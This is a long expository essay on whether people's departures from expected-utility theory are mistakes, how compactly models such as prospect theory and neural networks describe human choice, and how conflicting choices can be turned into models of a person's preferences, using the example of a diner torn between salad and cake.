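Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They found clear evidence for only two axioms that people correct their choices more readily to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite. One was transitivity, and the other was the condition Sen criticised with the cake example, that you should still pick the same thing after someone removes options you didn't want.

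They then tested this second condition on 451 new participants online. Participants who had adopted the axiom and violated it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This supports Nielsen and Rehbeck's interpretation, although the effect was much smaller than in the laboratory. But 78% of participants had adopted the axiom and 51% its opposite, so at least 29% had adopted both. Adopting a rule in the abstract is therefore weak evidence that someone understands it and wants to live by it.

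Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations of why people rarely correct violations of the independence axiom. People may reject the axiom, as Allais did, or they may not see how it applies, because it involves mixing one gamble with another. The violations are deliberate if the first explanation is right and unnoticed mistakes if the second is.

The results for another axiom, dominance, suggest that people often fail to notice violations. If one gamble gives you a better chance than another of winning more than any given amount, dominance requires you to choose it. It is hard to see why anyone would want worse odds, and 90% of the laboratory participants adopted the rule. Yet 85% of these people violated it at least once, and they left 49% of the violations uncorrected even after the experimenters pointed them out. Since people leave violations of dominance uncorrected, we can't conclude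 that they have considered and rejected independence when they leave a violation of it uncorrected.

Tiredness may also contribute. In one version of the experiment, participants had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, so they adopted more rules and had more conflicts to review. They left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball surveyed 596 Cornell University students about imaginary retirement investments, presenting the same decision in different ways. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers explained the inconsistency and let the student reconsider, without stating an axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck count this among the experiments in which people often revise their choices to fit the axioms. The students had no rule from an expert to defer to, but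 they may still have felt pressure to change an answer after hearing that it was inconsistent with another.

### Gambles with the risk removed

If people make mistakes because gambles are hard to value, they should make similar mistakes when the sums are just as hard but there is no risk. The economist Ryan Oprea tested this in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). Participants saw a hundred boxes, some containing money. Suppose ten contain $25 each and the rest are empty. In the ordinary gamble, the participant gets the contents of one box picked at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the participant gets the average of all hundred boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. People have to combine the same numbers to value either one, but their attitude to risk doesn't affect the value of the mirror.

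Participants overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many. They did much the same with the gambles, and those who made larger errors with mirrors tended to show the pattern more strongly with gambles. This pattern is one of the main findings behind prospect theory, the best-known descriptive rival to expected utility. Prospect theory explains the pattern as the result of people giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Oprea also found that people seemed averse to losses in mirrors where they couldn't lose anything.

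A simple habit could produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman doesn't want to do the sum and guesses a value halfway between the right answer and $12.50, the middle of the possible range. She will value the mirror with ten full boxes at $7.50 instead of $2.50, and a mirror with ninety full boxes at $17.50 instead of $22.50. If she values gambles the same way, she will seem to love long shots and dread small risks, though she may have no special feelings about risk and just be bad at estimating averages.

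In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues criticised this interpretation. Most of Oprea's participants made at least one mistake on questions that checked whether they understood the instructions. Those who made none valued the mirrors fairly accurately, but still showed the prospect-theory pattern with gambles. Some of the others may have thought that the mirrors were gambles too. But excluding everyone who made a mistake also excludes the people who find such tasks hardest, and Oprea's explanation is mainly about them. Most likely, difficulty accounts for some of what looks like a taste about risk, and people who understand the task well still have such tastes.

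Mirrors could also help test whether the Allais choices are mistakes. The averages are $24,000 and about $26,200 in the first pair of gambles, and $8,160 and $8,910 in the second. If a man wants more money but takes the smaller sum in a mirror, he has made an error. If he takes the larger sum in both mirrors but still makes the Allais choices when the risk is real, trouble working out averages can't explain his choices. He might value certainty, fear regret, or have failed to see that the two pairs are connected.

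### Why simpler animals might do better

The psychologist Keith Stanovich points out that many animals satisfy the axioms rather well, but people often violate them. He thinks this is because consistency is easier for simpler minds, and he gives three reasons why people find it hard.

People respond to more features of a situation than other animals do. For an animal, a piece of food may be the same outcome wherever it appears, but the polite guest cares whether her slice of cake is the largest on the plate. People also care about what their acts symbolise. A man may vote in every election because voting expresses who he is, even though he knows his vote will almost certainly never decide one. And people judge their own desires. A smoker may prefer to smoke but wish he preferred not to, and he can ask whether he approves of that wish.

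Stanovich cites evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People often reject low offers. In a version for chimpanzees, Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello found that the animals took what they could get and seemed not to care about fairness. When Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the right prefrontal cortex in human players, the players accepted more low offers and so came closer to maximising their own winnings.

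Rejecting a low offer or voting to express oneself needn't violate any axiom, since the outcomes can include such concerns, as they can the guest's manners. Context and symbolism therefore explain why an experimenter who describes the outcomes crudely will see more inconsistency in people than in chimpanzees, but they don't show that people fail to maximise expected utility.

The smoker's conflict is harder to remove by redescribing his options. Suppose he buys cigarettes on Friday, throws them away on Saturday and buys more on Sunday. He has paid twice. On Saturday he would have said that Friday's purchase was a mistake, but on Sunday he may think the mistake was throwing the cigarettes away. An animal that can't judge its own desires can't have this kind of conflict. To say which of the smoker's choices were errors, we have to decide which of his two attitudes represents him, and the axioms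 don't determine that.

Simplicity doesn't guarantee consistency, though. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman studied slime mould, a brainless organism that creeps towards food. They found that its choices between pairs of foods were transitive, but its preference between two foods could change when they added a third. The slime mould violated the same condition as the polite guest. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it as an open question whether it makes sense to apply decision theory to such an organism. If it does, some context effects come from the way an organism compares options rather than from richer concerns, and the same may be true of some context effects in people.

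### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists would say that the smoker has true preferences, and that temptation or inattention sometimes stops him from acting on them. They try to work out what he would choose without these influences. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in 2016 and called it preference purification. In their view, it treats a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, but the shell distorts them. They object that psychologists have found no such agent, and that the processes economists assign to the shell, such as attention, memory and feeling, produce people's preferences.

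They illustrate this with a cafeteria in which customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the display. Suppose a woman takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. An economist might say that she really prefers one of them and that the display misleads her. But suppose she has perfect attention, memory, self-control and powers of reasoning. She knows exactly how the display affects her, but she may still want the cake more when it is at the front. If she does, she has made no reasoning error, since logic doesn't require her cravings to stay the same when the display changes, and she has no hidden preference between cake and fruit for the economist to recover.

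Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who had defended a form of purification, replied that one can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner agent. On his account, a preference is an overall judgement based on everything a person considers relevant. People can get such judgements wrong, for example because they have false beliefs. An economist who says what they would prefer without those beliefs is making an ordinary "what if" claim and needn't assume that a second, rational person exists inside them.

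Hausman is right about cases in which we can point to the mistake. If the woman takes the cake because she misread the label and thinks it has no sugar, we can correct her belief and predict what she will do. If Oprea's participants take the smaller of two certain sums, we can show them the arithmetic. We can identify these mistakes without mentioning the axioms of decision theory. Infante and colleagues have the stronger argument when the inconsistency is the only evidence of a mistake. We can't tell which of the woman's choices was wrong, or whether either was, just from knowing that they depend on the display.

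The Allais choices are somewhere in between. People can make them without believing anything false. But some may not have noticed how the two pairs of options are connected, and someone could point this out to them. Savage and Allais disagreed about whether the connection gives them a reason to change their choices.

### Correction, deference or a new preference

When people revise a choice after an experimenter explains an axiom, they may be correcting an error, deferring to someone who seems to know the right answer, or forming a view on a question they had never considered. The revised choice can look the same in all three cases.

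Deference can't explain everything in these experiments. In Osnabrück, the argument for Savage moved 53% of its readers, and the argument for Allais moved 36% to the pattern he defended. If people had just obeyed the experimenter, the two figures should have been about the same. But both arguments moved many people, so deference could still explain a good deal of the change. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a 2026 paper on the same dispute, distinguishes between experiments that introduce the axioms in the abstract and experiments that confront people directly. Abstract rules have mostly produced revisions in Savage's favour, while arguments about particular gambles have not, which also suggests that the method influences the answer.

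A better experiment would combine the existing designs. Participants would make the Allais choices, both as gambles and as mirrors, and then read the arguments for Savage and Allais in random order, with a chance to revise after each. A second group would read an equally fluent defence of an absurd rule. A third group would choose again without reading anything, to show how much people's choices vary anyway. A month later, a different experimenter who didn't know what anyone had read would offer all the participants new gambles for real money.

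| If revisions are mostly | People would revise towards | A month later they would |
|---|---|---|
| corrected errors | the axiom, whichever argument they read first | follow the axiom with the new gambles |
| deference | whatever they read last, even the absurd rule | return to their original pattern |
| new preferences | a position that depends on which argument they read first | keep the position they had adopted |

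The month's delay matters because Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory sessions took about an hour, too short to show whether people would stick with their revisions. A person could also make lasting revisions towards the choices Allais defended, which would be evidence that the formula leaves out something that person cares about.

Even this experiment couldn't fully separate a corrected error from a new preference. If everyone ended up following the axiom, they might all have formed the same new preference because the argument for it was good. This difference doesn't matter for predicting their later choices, but it matters for whether their first choices were mistakes when they made them. Savage had presented his axioms at the same conference where he violated them, so his choices fell short of a standard he already held. Most people who face the Allais gambles have never thought about independence,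 and their choice after reading about it may reflect their first opinion on the subject.

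## How compactly human choice can be described

Many of people's departures from expected utility follow regular patterns, whether or not they are mistakes. Anyone who wants to predict people's choices, or to infer preferences from them, needs a description of these patterns. If a few numbers are enough to describe them, a theory of rational action that has to refer to the human mind could still be short, but otherwise it may have to include most of what is in a psychology textbook.

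### Prospect theory's formula

Prospect theory keeps the basic shape of expected utility. It assigns each outcome a value and a weight, multiplies them and adds up the results. But the values belong to gains and losses, measured from a reference point such as what the person has now, and the weights aren't probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the numbers in the formula from the choices of 25 graduate students. With their median estimates, the value of gaining or losing *x* dollars is

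*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for a loss

The exponent makes each extra dollar matter slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. If a gamble has a single prize, the weight on winning it is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

where *p* is the chance of winning and γ is 0.61. Losses have the same formula with 0.69. If there are several prizes, the weight on each is *w* of the chance of winning at least that much, minus *w* of the chance of winning more.

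Take a 5% chance of $100. The weight is about 0.13 and the value of $100 is about 57.5, so the gamble is worth about 7.6. A certain $10 is also worth 7.6, so the formula predicts that people will find the gamble as good as $10, twice its average payoff. The same calculation for other chances of winning $100 gives these results:

| Chance of $100 | Average payoff | Formula's price | Students' median price |
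|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $10 | $14 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| 50% | $50 | $37 | $36 |
| 75% | $75 | $53 | $52 |
| 95% | $95 | $77 | $78 |

The agreement is impressive for so short a formula, although Tversky and Kahneman had fitted it to these students' answers. The formula is less accurate for coin tosses that mix gains and losses. With the median parameter values, it implies that people will risk losing $100 only if they could win about $274, but the students typically asked for $202.

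No formula of this kind could predict every answer, because the students' own answers varied. When they priced the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55. To judge a theory fairly, we need to know how much of people's behaviour anyone could predict from a description of the gamble.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure that takes this into account:

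completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

They applied it to 8,906 prices that 179 students in Zurich put on 50 gambles, each with two possible outcomes. Their naive rule predicts that everyone values a gamble at its average payoff. They estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table that predicts a student's price for each gamble as the average price other students gave it.

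| Prediction rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility, one fitted number | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory, four fitted numbers | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

No rule that considers only the prizes and their probabilities could do much better than prospect theory on these gambles. Most of the remaining error comes from differences between people and from their inconsistency. Predicting it would require facts about the individual, such as how that person had priced other gambles.

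Some behaviour is harder to summarise. Fudenberg and colleagues also studied people trying to write sequences that looked like coin tosses, and the best theory they tested was only 24% complete.

A theory's completeness also depends on the naive rule it is compared with. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) used the midpoint between the two prizes as the naive rule, instead of the average payoff, and considered only the 25 gambles over gains. Expected utility was then 62% complete, prospect theory 97%, and the average payoff, now scored as a theory, 49%.

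A theory may also score high only because it can fit almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) tested this in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* by fitting each theory to randomly generated prices for the gambles over gains. They required only that each price lie between the gamble's two prizes and that better odds or bigger prizes never lower it. A theory's restrictiveness is the average share of the naive rule's error that remains after fitting, so a theory that can fit any data has a restrictiveness of 0.

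| Numbers the theory may adjust | Completeness on real prices | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Curve of the value function (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |
| Curve of the value function, one number for weights | 84% | 0.43 |
| Two numbers for weights | 91% | 0.49 |
| All three | 95% | 0.29 |

With all three numbers, prospect theory removes 71% of the naive error even when the prices are nearly arbitrary. The 95% it removes on real prices is therefore less remarkable than it looks, though still well above what flexibility alone would give. The version with only the two numbers for weights offers a better trade-off, because it is four points less complete but rules out far more patterns of prices. On gambles with three outcomes, the full theory's restrictiveness was higher, at 0.50.

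### How many numbers one person needs

These scores describe the average student. In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) asked which theory gives the shortest description of each of the same 179 students' 50 answers. The length of a description has one part that shrinks as the theory fits the answers better, and a penalty that grows with the range of answers the theory could have fitted.

Cueva's penalty takes into account the range of answers a theory can produce as well as how many adjustable numbers it has. In one simulation, two theories each had two adjustable numbers, but one could produce a much wider range of answers. When the narrower theory had generated the data, criteria that only count adjustable numbers identified it 48% of the time, no better than chance, while Cueva's method identified it 99% of the time.

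For 86 of the 179 students, the best description used one number for how the student weights probabilities, plus a measure of noise. Another 56 needed two numbers for the weights. Only 15 needed the full version of prospect theory, with four numbers. To beat the one-number theory, the full version had to fit well enough to save about 17 bits in describing a student's answers, and it usually didn't.

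This much compression depends on the criterion and the amount of data. Cross-validation, which tests how well a theory fitted to some of a student's answers predicts the rest, favoured the full version for 78 students. With thousands of answers from each student, small improvements in fit would add up and could justify longer descriptions.

A short formula is also of limited use until someone supplies its numbers. Einsiedler drew numbers for prospect theory at random from a wide range and used each set to predict the average student's prices. On average, the predictions were worse than guessing the midpoint of the prizes. Averaging the predictions from all the sets first would have given a completeness of 81%, so the individual predictions did badly because they varied so much. When Einsiedler drew the numbers from a range based on earlier experiments with other people, completeness was 64%,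 compared with 97% for numbers fitted to the students themselves.

### Ten thousand gambles

Fifty gambles are a tiny sample of the possible ones. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices for 9,831 different pairs of gambles, over thirty times as many as the largest earlier collection. They added another 1,000 pairs in a replication.

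They used the data to search through whole classes of theories. To find the best version of expected utility, for example, they let a neural network learn a utility function of any shape but kept the rest of the formula fixed. For prospect theory, the network could also learn how to weight the probabilities. The least restricted network could combine all the information about both gambles in any way. They tested each network on gambles it had not been trained on.

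| What the network could learn | Pairs for which it predicted the more popular gamble |
|---|---|
| A utility function | 81.4% |
| A utility function and probability weights | 82.3% |
| Any rule that uses both gambles | 84.8% |

The networks learned much of what theorists had proposed. The learned utility function flattened for larger amounts and treated gains and losses differently. The learned weights exaggerated low and medium probabilities, though much less than prospect theory usually does.

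A fixed utility function already achieves most of the attainable accuracy by this measure, but the measure counts only which gamble was more popular. Peterson and colleagues mainly compared errors in predicting what share of people would choose each gamble. Those errors fell most when the value of one gamble could depend on the other. Letting the utility of a prize depend on the other prizes in the same gamble helped only a little, and much less than letting it depend on the prizes in the competing gamble. So $20 may count for less when the alternative could pay $100. A person who chooses like this has no single utility function for money, and may violate transitivity as well as independence.

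Peterson and colleagues then built a more readable model that did about as well, with 84.2%. It has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses extra weight, and two probability weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that exaggerates small ones. Two neural networks take both gambles as input and set how these functions are blended. The functions are as compact as those in prospect theory, but nobody has reduced the blending to a one-line formula. The blend depends mostly on the outcomes, such as the largest and smallest amounts at stake.

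When Peterson and colleagues trained the networks on only as much data as earlier researchers had, human-devised theories tended to predict better. The flexible networks overtook them as the data grew. Theories of choice may therefore have been short partly because there was too little data to support longer ones. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for games, in which the outcome also depends on another player. A neural network predicted over 90,000 choices in more than 2,400 games better than the leading theories did.

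### Centaur and the tiny networks

In 2025 the journal *Nature* published two models of human behaviour of very different sizes. Marcel Binz and colleagues presented the larger one, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started from a language model with about 70 billion adjustable numbers and trained it further on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur takes a description of an experiment in ordinary language and predicts what a participant will do. It predicted the behaviour of people left out of its training data better than existing psychological models.

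Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar took the opposite approach in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*. They studied tasks in which a person or animal chooses repeatedly and learns from the rewards. Their networks often had only one to four units, so they carried only that many numbers from each choice to the next. Across six tasks and eight datasets, these networks predicted individuals' choices better than the classical models did.

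A network this small can be studied in full. In a simple classical model, the learner keeps an estimate of how good an option is and moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reward. If the fraction is a fifth, a reward of 1 raises an estimate of 0.5 to 0.6, and an estimate of 0.9 to 0.92. Ji-An and colleagues plotted how the numbers in their networks changed after each reward and found that the fraction can vary with the learner's current state. The networks are compact in that they store little information from past trials, but they have more adjustable numbers than the classical models and a more elaborate rule for updating their memory.

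The two results are compatible because they describe different things. A tiny network describes one person doing one task, and describing the same person doing another task requires another network. Centaur covers 160 experiments and must also interpret the instructions for each. Its size therefore doesn't show that any particular human choice is complicated.

Several critics doubt that Centaur explains anything about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanisms and could potentially model any behavioural data, including non-human data. The objection that it could model any data resembles the worry behind restrictiveness, that fitting human data is weak evidence for a model that could have fitted anything. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system that thinks and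 one that doesn't could get the same score if researchers compare only their outputs, so Centaur's defenders need a separate argument that its processes are humanlike.

Binz and colleagues described prediction across many settings as a first step towards a unified theory, which leaves room for a later account of mechanisms. The criticism hardly matters for predicting what people will do, but it matters a great deal for inferring their preferences, because a model can predict behaviour well, as a network did with the simulated walkers, and still have learned almost nothing about what anyone wants.

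### Programs that write theories

Researchers have also begun to automate the search for models that people can read. Castro and colleagues (2025) and Rmus and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short programs that might produce people's choices, and then fitted the programs to human or animal data. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) notes that the resulting models are interpretable because they are written as code.

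*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) compares two such methods, GeCCo and SPICE. In GeCCo, a language model writes Python functions and revises them based on how well they predict behaviour. SPICE trains neural networks to predict behaviour, then looks for simple equations that describe what the networks do. GeCCo can in principle propose almost any mechanism, but it inherits biases from the language model's training data. SPICE depends less on what earlier theorists have written, but the equations it can find are more limited.

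Both methods can produce different programs that predict exactly the same behaviour, so observing more choices could not decide between them. *Toward an automated science of the mind* suggests adding constraints during the search. But a constraint that favours short programs would not be enough to identify what people want, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

### From gambles to careers

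Nearly everyone prefers more money to less, so an experimenter studying gambles already knows how people rank the prizes. The experimenter also tells them the probabilities, so a model only has to describe how people respond to amounts and chances, and a few numbers do this fairly well. When someone chooses between a career playing the clarinet and a career in law, the ranking of the outcomes is the main thing we don't know, and a career isn't a quantity *x* that a formula can raise to the power of 0.88. A short description of how people gamble is therefore compatible with the length claim, that a person's utility function is very long.

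Prospect theory also applies only after a person has settled what the options and outcomes are. Tversky and Kahneman called this earlier stage framing and wrote that "no formal theory of framing is available". In the laboratory, the experimenter does most of the framing by putting two gambles on a screen. Someone deciding whether to forgive a friend has to work out what the options are, how far ahead to look and what would count as a loss. If the value a person places on a sum of money depends on what the other gamble offers, the value they place on a friendship probably depends at least as much on context.

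Even measuring how complete a theory of such choices is would be hard. The lookup table works because many people priced the same 50 gambles, so their answers can be averaged. No two people face the same choice between careers, and few people face one often enough to average their own answers.

Risks to life raise a further difficulty, because the probabilities are often tiny. The 1992 formula for losses gives a risk of one in 100,000 a weight about 35 times its probability. But Tversky and Kahneman recommended the formula as a good approximation only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. They noted that people may greatly exaggerate very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. We therefore can't use the formula to predict whether a cyclist facing a given risk of a fatal accident will ignore it or think of nothing else.

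Results from the laboratory are still useful outside it because they suggest that some corrections for human psychology could be short, at least where people face explicit odds. But they give no reason to expect a short account of what people value.

### Why a description isn't a standard

Suppose a woman's choices fit the 1992 formula exactly, and she asks an adviser how much to pay for a 5% chance of $100. An adviser who copies the formula tells her to pay up to about $10. Another, who keeps her value function but uses the real probability, tells her to pay no more than about $3.30. The two have equally good descriptions of how she chooses, but they disagree about whether the extra weight she gives small chances is something she cares about or an error. The formula's accuracy doesn't settle that.

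Describing human choice more accurately wouldn't help define rational action. In some of the problems that Peterson and colleagues studied, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. Some people still chose the worse gamble, so the mixture model includes a fixed probability that they will. Leaving this out would make the model predict less well, but nobody would want an adviser to recommend the worse gamble as often as people choose it. Peterson and colleagues accordingly presented their model as descriptive and left it to human ingenuity to turn it into a normative theory.

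## Ways of modelling a person's preferences

To turn a description of a person's choices into a model of their preferences, a modeller has to decide which parts of the description show what the person wants. Economists have to decide this when they judge whether a policy makes people better off, and so does anyone who builds a machine to act for someone else.

A woman has lunch at the same restaurant 20 times. For ten of the lunches she orders a day ahead, and picks salad over cake nine times. For the other ten she chooses when the trolley arrives at her table, and picks salad twice. A friend now has to order for her and wants to know which she prefers.

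### One utility function plus noise

The simplest model gives the diner one utility function and treats her departures from it as random mistakes, as in noisy rationality. The model doesn't depend on when she chose, so we can pool the data. She chose salad 11 times in 20, so the odds are 11 to 9. With her reliability set at 1, the utility of salad exceeds that of cake by the natural logarithm of 11/9, or 0.20, so she is nearly indifferent.

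This describes her badly on every occasion. She chooses decisively both a day ahead and at the table, but makes opposite choices. If timing made no difference, 11 salads in 20 lunches would be split this unevenly between the two settings only about once in 180 times. But the friend can notice the problem only if somebody wrote down when she ordered, because the model fits the totals perfectly.

The pooled model is still good enough for some purposes. If a kitchen serves many customers like her and half of them order ahead, the model correctly predicts that it needs 11 salads and 9 cakes for every 20 lunches. But if the restaurant stops taking advance orders and the kitchen keeps using the model, it will prepare 11 salads for every 20 lunches and sell about four.

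### Present bias

We can instead fit the two settings separately. The gap in favour of salad is then ln 9 = 2.20 a day ahead and ln(2/8) = −1.39 at the table. A present-bias model explains the difference by supposing that people give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give the standard formula, in which a person at time *t* values a stream of consumption at

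*u*(*c*ₜ) + *b* × [δ*u*(*c*ₜ₊₁) + δ²*u*(*c*ₜ₊₂) + …]

Here δ is ordinary discounting, and *b*, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks everything that isn't happening now. (Economists usually write β for *b*, but β already stands for reliability here.)

Suppose cake gives the diner *E* more pleasure than salad while she eats it, and salad gives her *H* more benefit than cake afterwards. We can ignore δ over so short a time. If she chooses a day ahead, she discounts both effects because both lie in the future, but at the table she discounts only the benefit of the salad.

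*b*(*H* − *E*) = 2.20

*bH* − *E* = −1.39

These are two equations with three unknowns. If *b* is 0.5, then *E* is about 7.2 and *H* about 11.6. If *b* is 0.8, they are about 17.9 and 20.7. Both solutions fit perfectly, and observing more lunches in the same two settings wouldn't help us choose between them. Her choices between money today and money next week might help, if she is as impatient about money as she is about food.

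Many economists would remove *b* as a bias and look at *H* − *E*, which is positive in both solutions, so the friend should order salad. But another explanation fits the data equally well. Perhaps the diner weighs everything correctly at the table, but a day ahead she can't imagine how good the cake will taste, so she counts only half its pleasure. Then *H* − *E*/2 = 2.20 and *H* − *E* = −1.39, which gives an *E* of about 7.2 and an *H* of about 5.8. In that case, the bias is in the advance order and the friend should order cake.

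Bernheim and Rangel describe both sides of this dispute. Some trust the early choice because choosing in advance protects against lapses of self-control. Others trust the late one because people fully appreciate a reward only in the moment and over-intellectualise it beforehand. We can't tell from the choices alone which one is the mistake, so whoever uses the model has to decide.

Her choices could still show that both stories are wrong, since both depend on time. If the friend asks her to order tomorrow's lunch while today's trolley is beside her, both predict she will order salad. If she orders cake instead, seeing it matters more than the delay.

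### Ranking only what the choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel's own method lets an adviser rank options without deciding which of a person's conflicting choices was the mistake. In their terms, a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. The adviser should rank *x* above *y* only in that case. If she unambiguously chooses neither over the other, the adviser should leave them unranked.

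Taken literally, this rule couldn't rank salad and cake, because she ordered cake once among the ten advance orders. Somebody first has to decide that the rarer choice in each setting was a mistake. Her choices are then salad a day ahead and cake at the table. The rule still doesn't rank them, because she chooses each when the other is available.

One could avoid the conflict by describing the options more finely, as "salad that I ordered yesterday" and "salad that I chose from the trolley". Bernheim and Rangel don't do this because neither of those options exists any more when the friend orders, so her choices between them would give the friend no guidance. They suggest treating a feature as part of the option if it stays the same when somebody else makes the decision, as the colour of a car does. The moment at which she chose doesn't stay the same, so they class it as an ancillary condition,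 one that may affect her choice but that a planner should ignore. This partly answers Broome's emptiness problem without requiring a view about which differences are rational to care about. They accept that analysts may classify features differently.

The criterion never ranks options in a circle, even when a person's choices between pairs do. Suppose the scholar prefers full professor to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. If the dean offers all three contracts at once, the scholar has to take one, say the full professorship. Because the scholar chose it when the assistant professorship was available, the criterion no longer ranks assistant above full, which breaks the circle. The same happens whichever contract the scholar takes. Bernheim and Rangel prove this for any finite number of options, provided we know what the person would choose from every finite menu. They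 also prove that no other criterion that always respects people's choices can rank more pairs of options than theirs.

It can be useful where people's choices are only partly inconsistent. The man who would pay up to $4 for chocolates after thinking of a low number, and up to $9 after thinking of a high one, would buy them at $3 in either case, so a shop that offers them at $3 makes him better off. He would refuse them at $10 in either case. Between $4 and $9, his choices don't settle whether buying the chocolates would make him better off. Similarly, if the diner never takes soup when salad or cake is on offer, the friend at least knows not to order soup.

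The method assumes little psychology, only a view about which choices are slips and which conditions are ancillary. But each new setting we study can remove rankings and never add any. With enough settings the criterion might rank almost nothing, and Bernheim and Rangel would then discard choices that people made when they were confused or manipulated. If the friend discards the trolley choices on those grounds, the criterion ranks salad first, but we are again arguing about which choice was the mistake. The method can also fail when the choices agree. If the diner misread the menu every time and thought the cake had no sugar, she might choose it in both settings. Unless someone discarded those choices, the criterion would rank cake first, and the error would be discovered only when somebody told her about the sugar.

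### Several utility functions at once

A set of utility functions can also model a person with conflicting preferences, as it does agents who can't compare some lotteries. The diner would have a planning function, in which salad is 2.20 above cake, and a table function, in which cake is 1.39 above salad. One option is better for her only if it is better under both functions, so this model doesn't rank salad against cake either. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this rule is the same as their criterion whenever the person maximises one utility function in each setting and could face any menu in any setting.

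It does keep the sizes of the gaps, which can matter when one option is a compromise. Suppose the restaurant adds a fruit tart, and the diner's choices show that she values it 0.40 less than salad when she plans and 0.20 less than cake at the table.

| | Planning function | Table function | Largest shortfall from the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 2.20 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Tart | 1.80 | 1.19 | 0.40 |
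| Cake | 0 | 1.39 | 2.20 |

No option beats another under both functions, but a friend who wants to avoid a bad mistake by either standard would order the tart, and would choose salad over cake if the tart ran out. This advice requires a common unit for the two functions, and we got our numbers by assuming that she is equally reliable in both settings. If the waiter's presence makes her only half as reliable at the table, the true gap there is 2.78 rather than 1.39. Salad's largest shortfall is then greater than cake's, so without the tart the friend should order cake.

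Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend models of this family because they make hard choices explicit. They suggest, among other things, a utility that covers an interval, which for this diner would put salad's advantage anywhere from −1.39 to 2.20. But such an interval could also describe a woman who can't compare salad with cake and picks arbitrarily. A discount would help to tell the two women apart, like the extra dollar in Thornley's example of the egg and the album. Our diner knows what she wants each time, so a large enough discount should change her choice, and we could work out how large from the gap.

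The model also can't predict what she will choose in a setting nobody has tried. If she phones in her order an hour before lunch, we need some psychology to know which of the two functions will apply, or whether a third will.

### Following the decision as it unfolds

Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, offers some of that psychology. It starts from expected utility and adds one feature of human deliberation at a time. Kaj Sotala (2010) summarised the theory for LessWrong in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*.

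| Stage | What it adds | What turns it back into the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deterministic expected utility | The person weighs payoffs by probabilities and takes the option with the higher total | |
| 2. Random | Attention to each possible event varies between occasions, so the totals vary too | No variation in attention |
| 3. Sequential | The person adds up several impressions and acts when one option's lead reaches a threshold | A single impression |
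| 4. Random walk | Earlier experience can give one option a head start | No head start |
| 5. Linear system | Early or late impressions can count for more | Equal weight for all |
| 6. Approach-avoidance | The consequences of an act get more attention as the person comes closer to committing to it | No effect of closeness |
| 7. Decision field theory | Each impression takes some time, and as that time shrinks the preference moves almost continuously | A fixed time for each impression |

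Suppose cake makes the diner sleepy, which matters only if she has a busy afternoon. Salad is better if the afternoon is busy, and cake is better by the same amount if it is quiet. At stage 1, if she thinks a busy afternoon is more likely, she always takes salad. At stage 2, she sometimes happens to think about a quiet afternoon, and then she takes cake.

Stage 3 makes the outcome depend on how long she deliberates. If each thought has a 0.6 probability of favouring salad and she acts on her first thought, she takes salad 60% of the time. If she waits until one option is five thoughts ahead, she takes salad 88% of the time, because the less likely option rarely gets that far ahead first.

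Stage 4 can produce something close to her actual behaviour. Suppose cake starts two thoughts ahead because she enjoyed it last time. A day before lunch she is in no hurry, so she waits until one option leads by eight thoughts, and she picks salad 91% of the time. At the table, with the waiter standing there, she settles for a lead of three. Cake then needs only one more thought to win, and she picks salad 37% of the time, even though her values and her view of the afternoon haven't changed.

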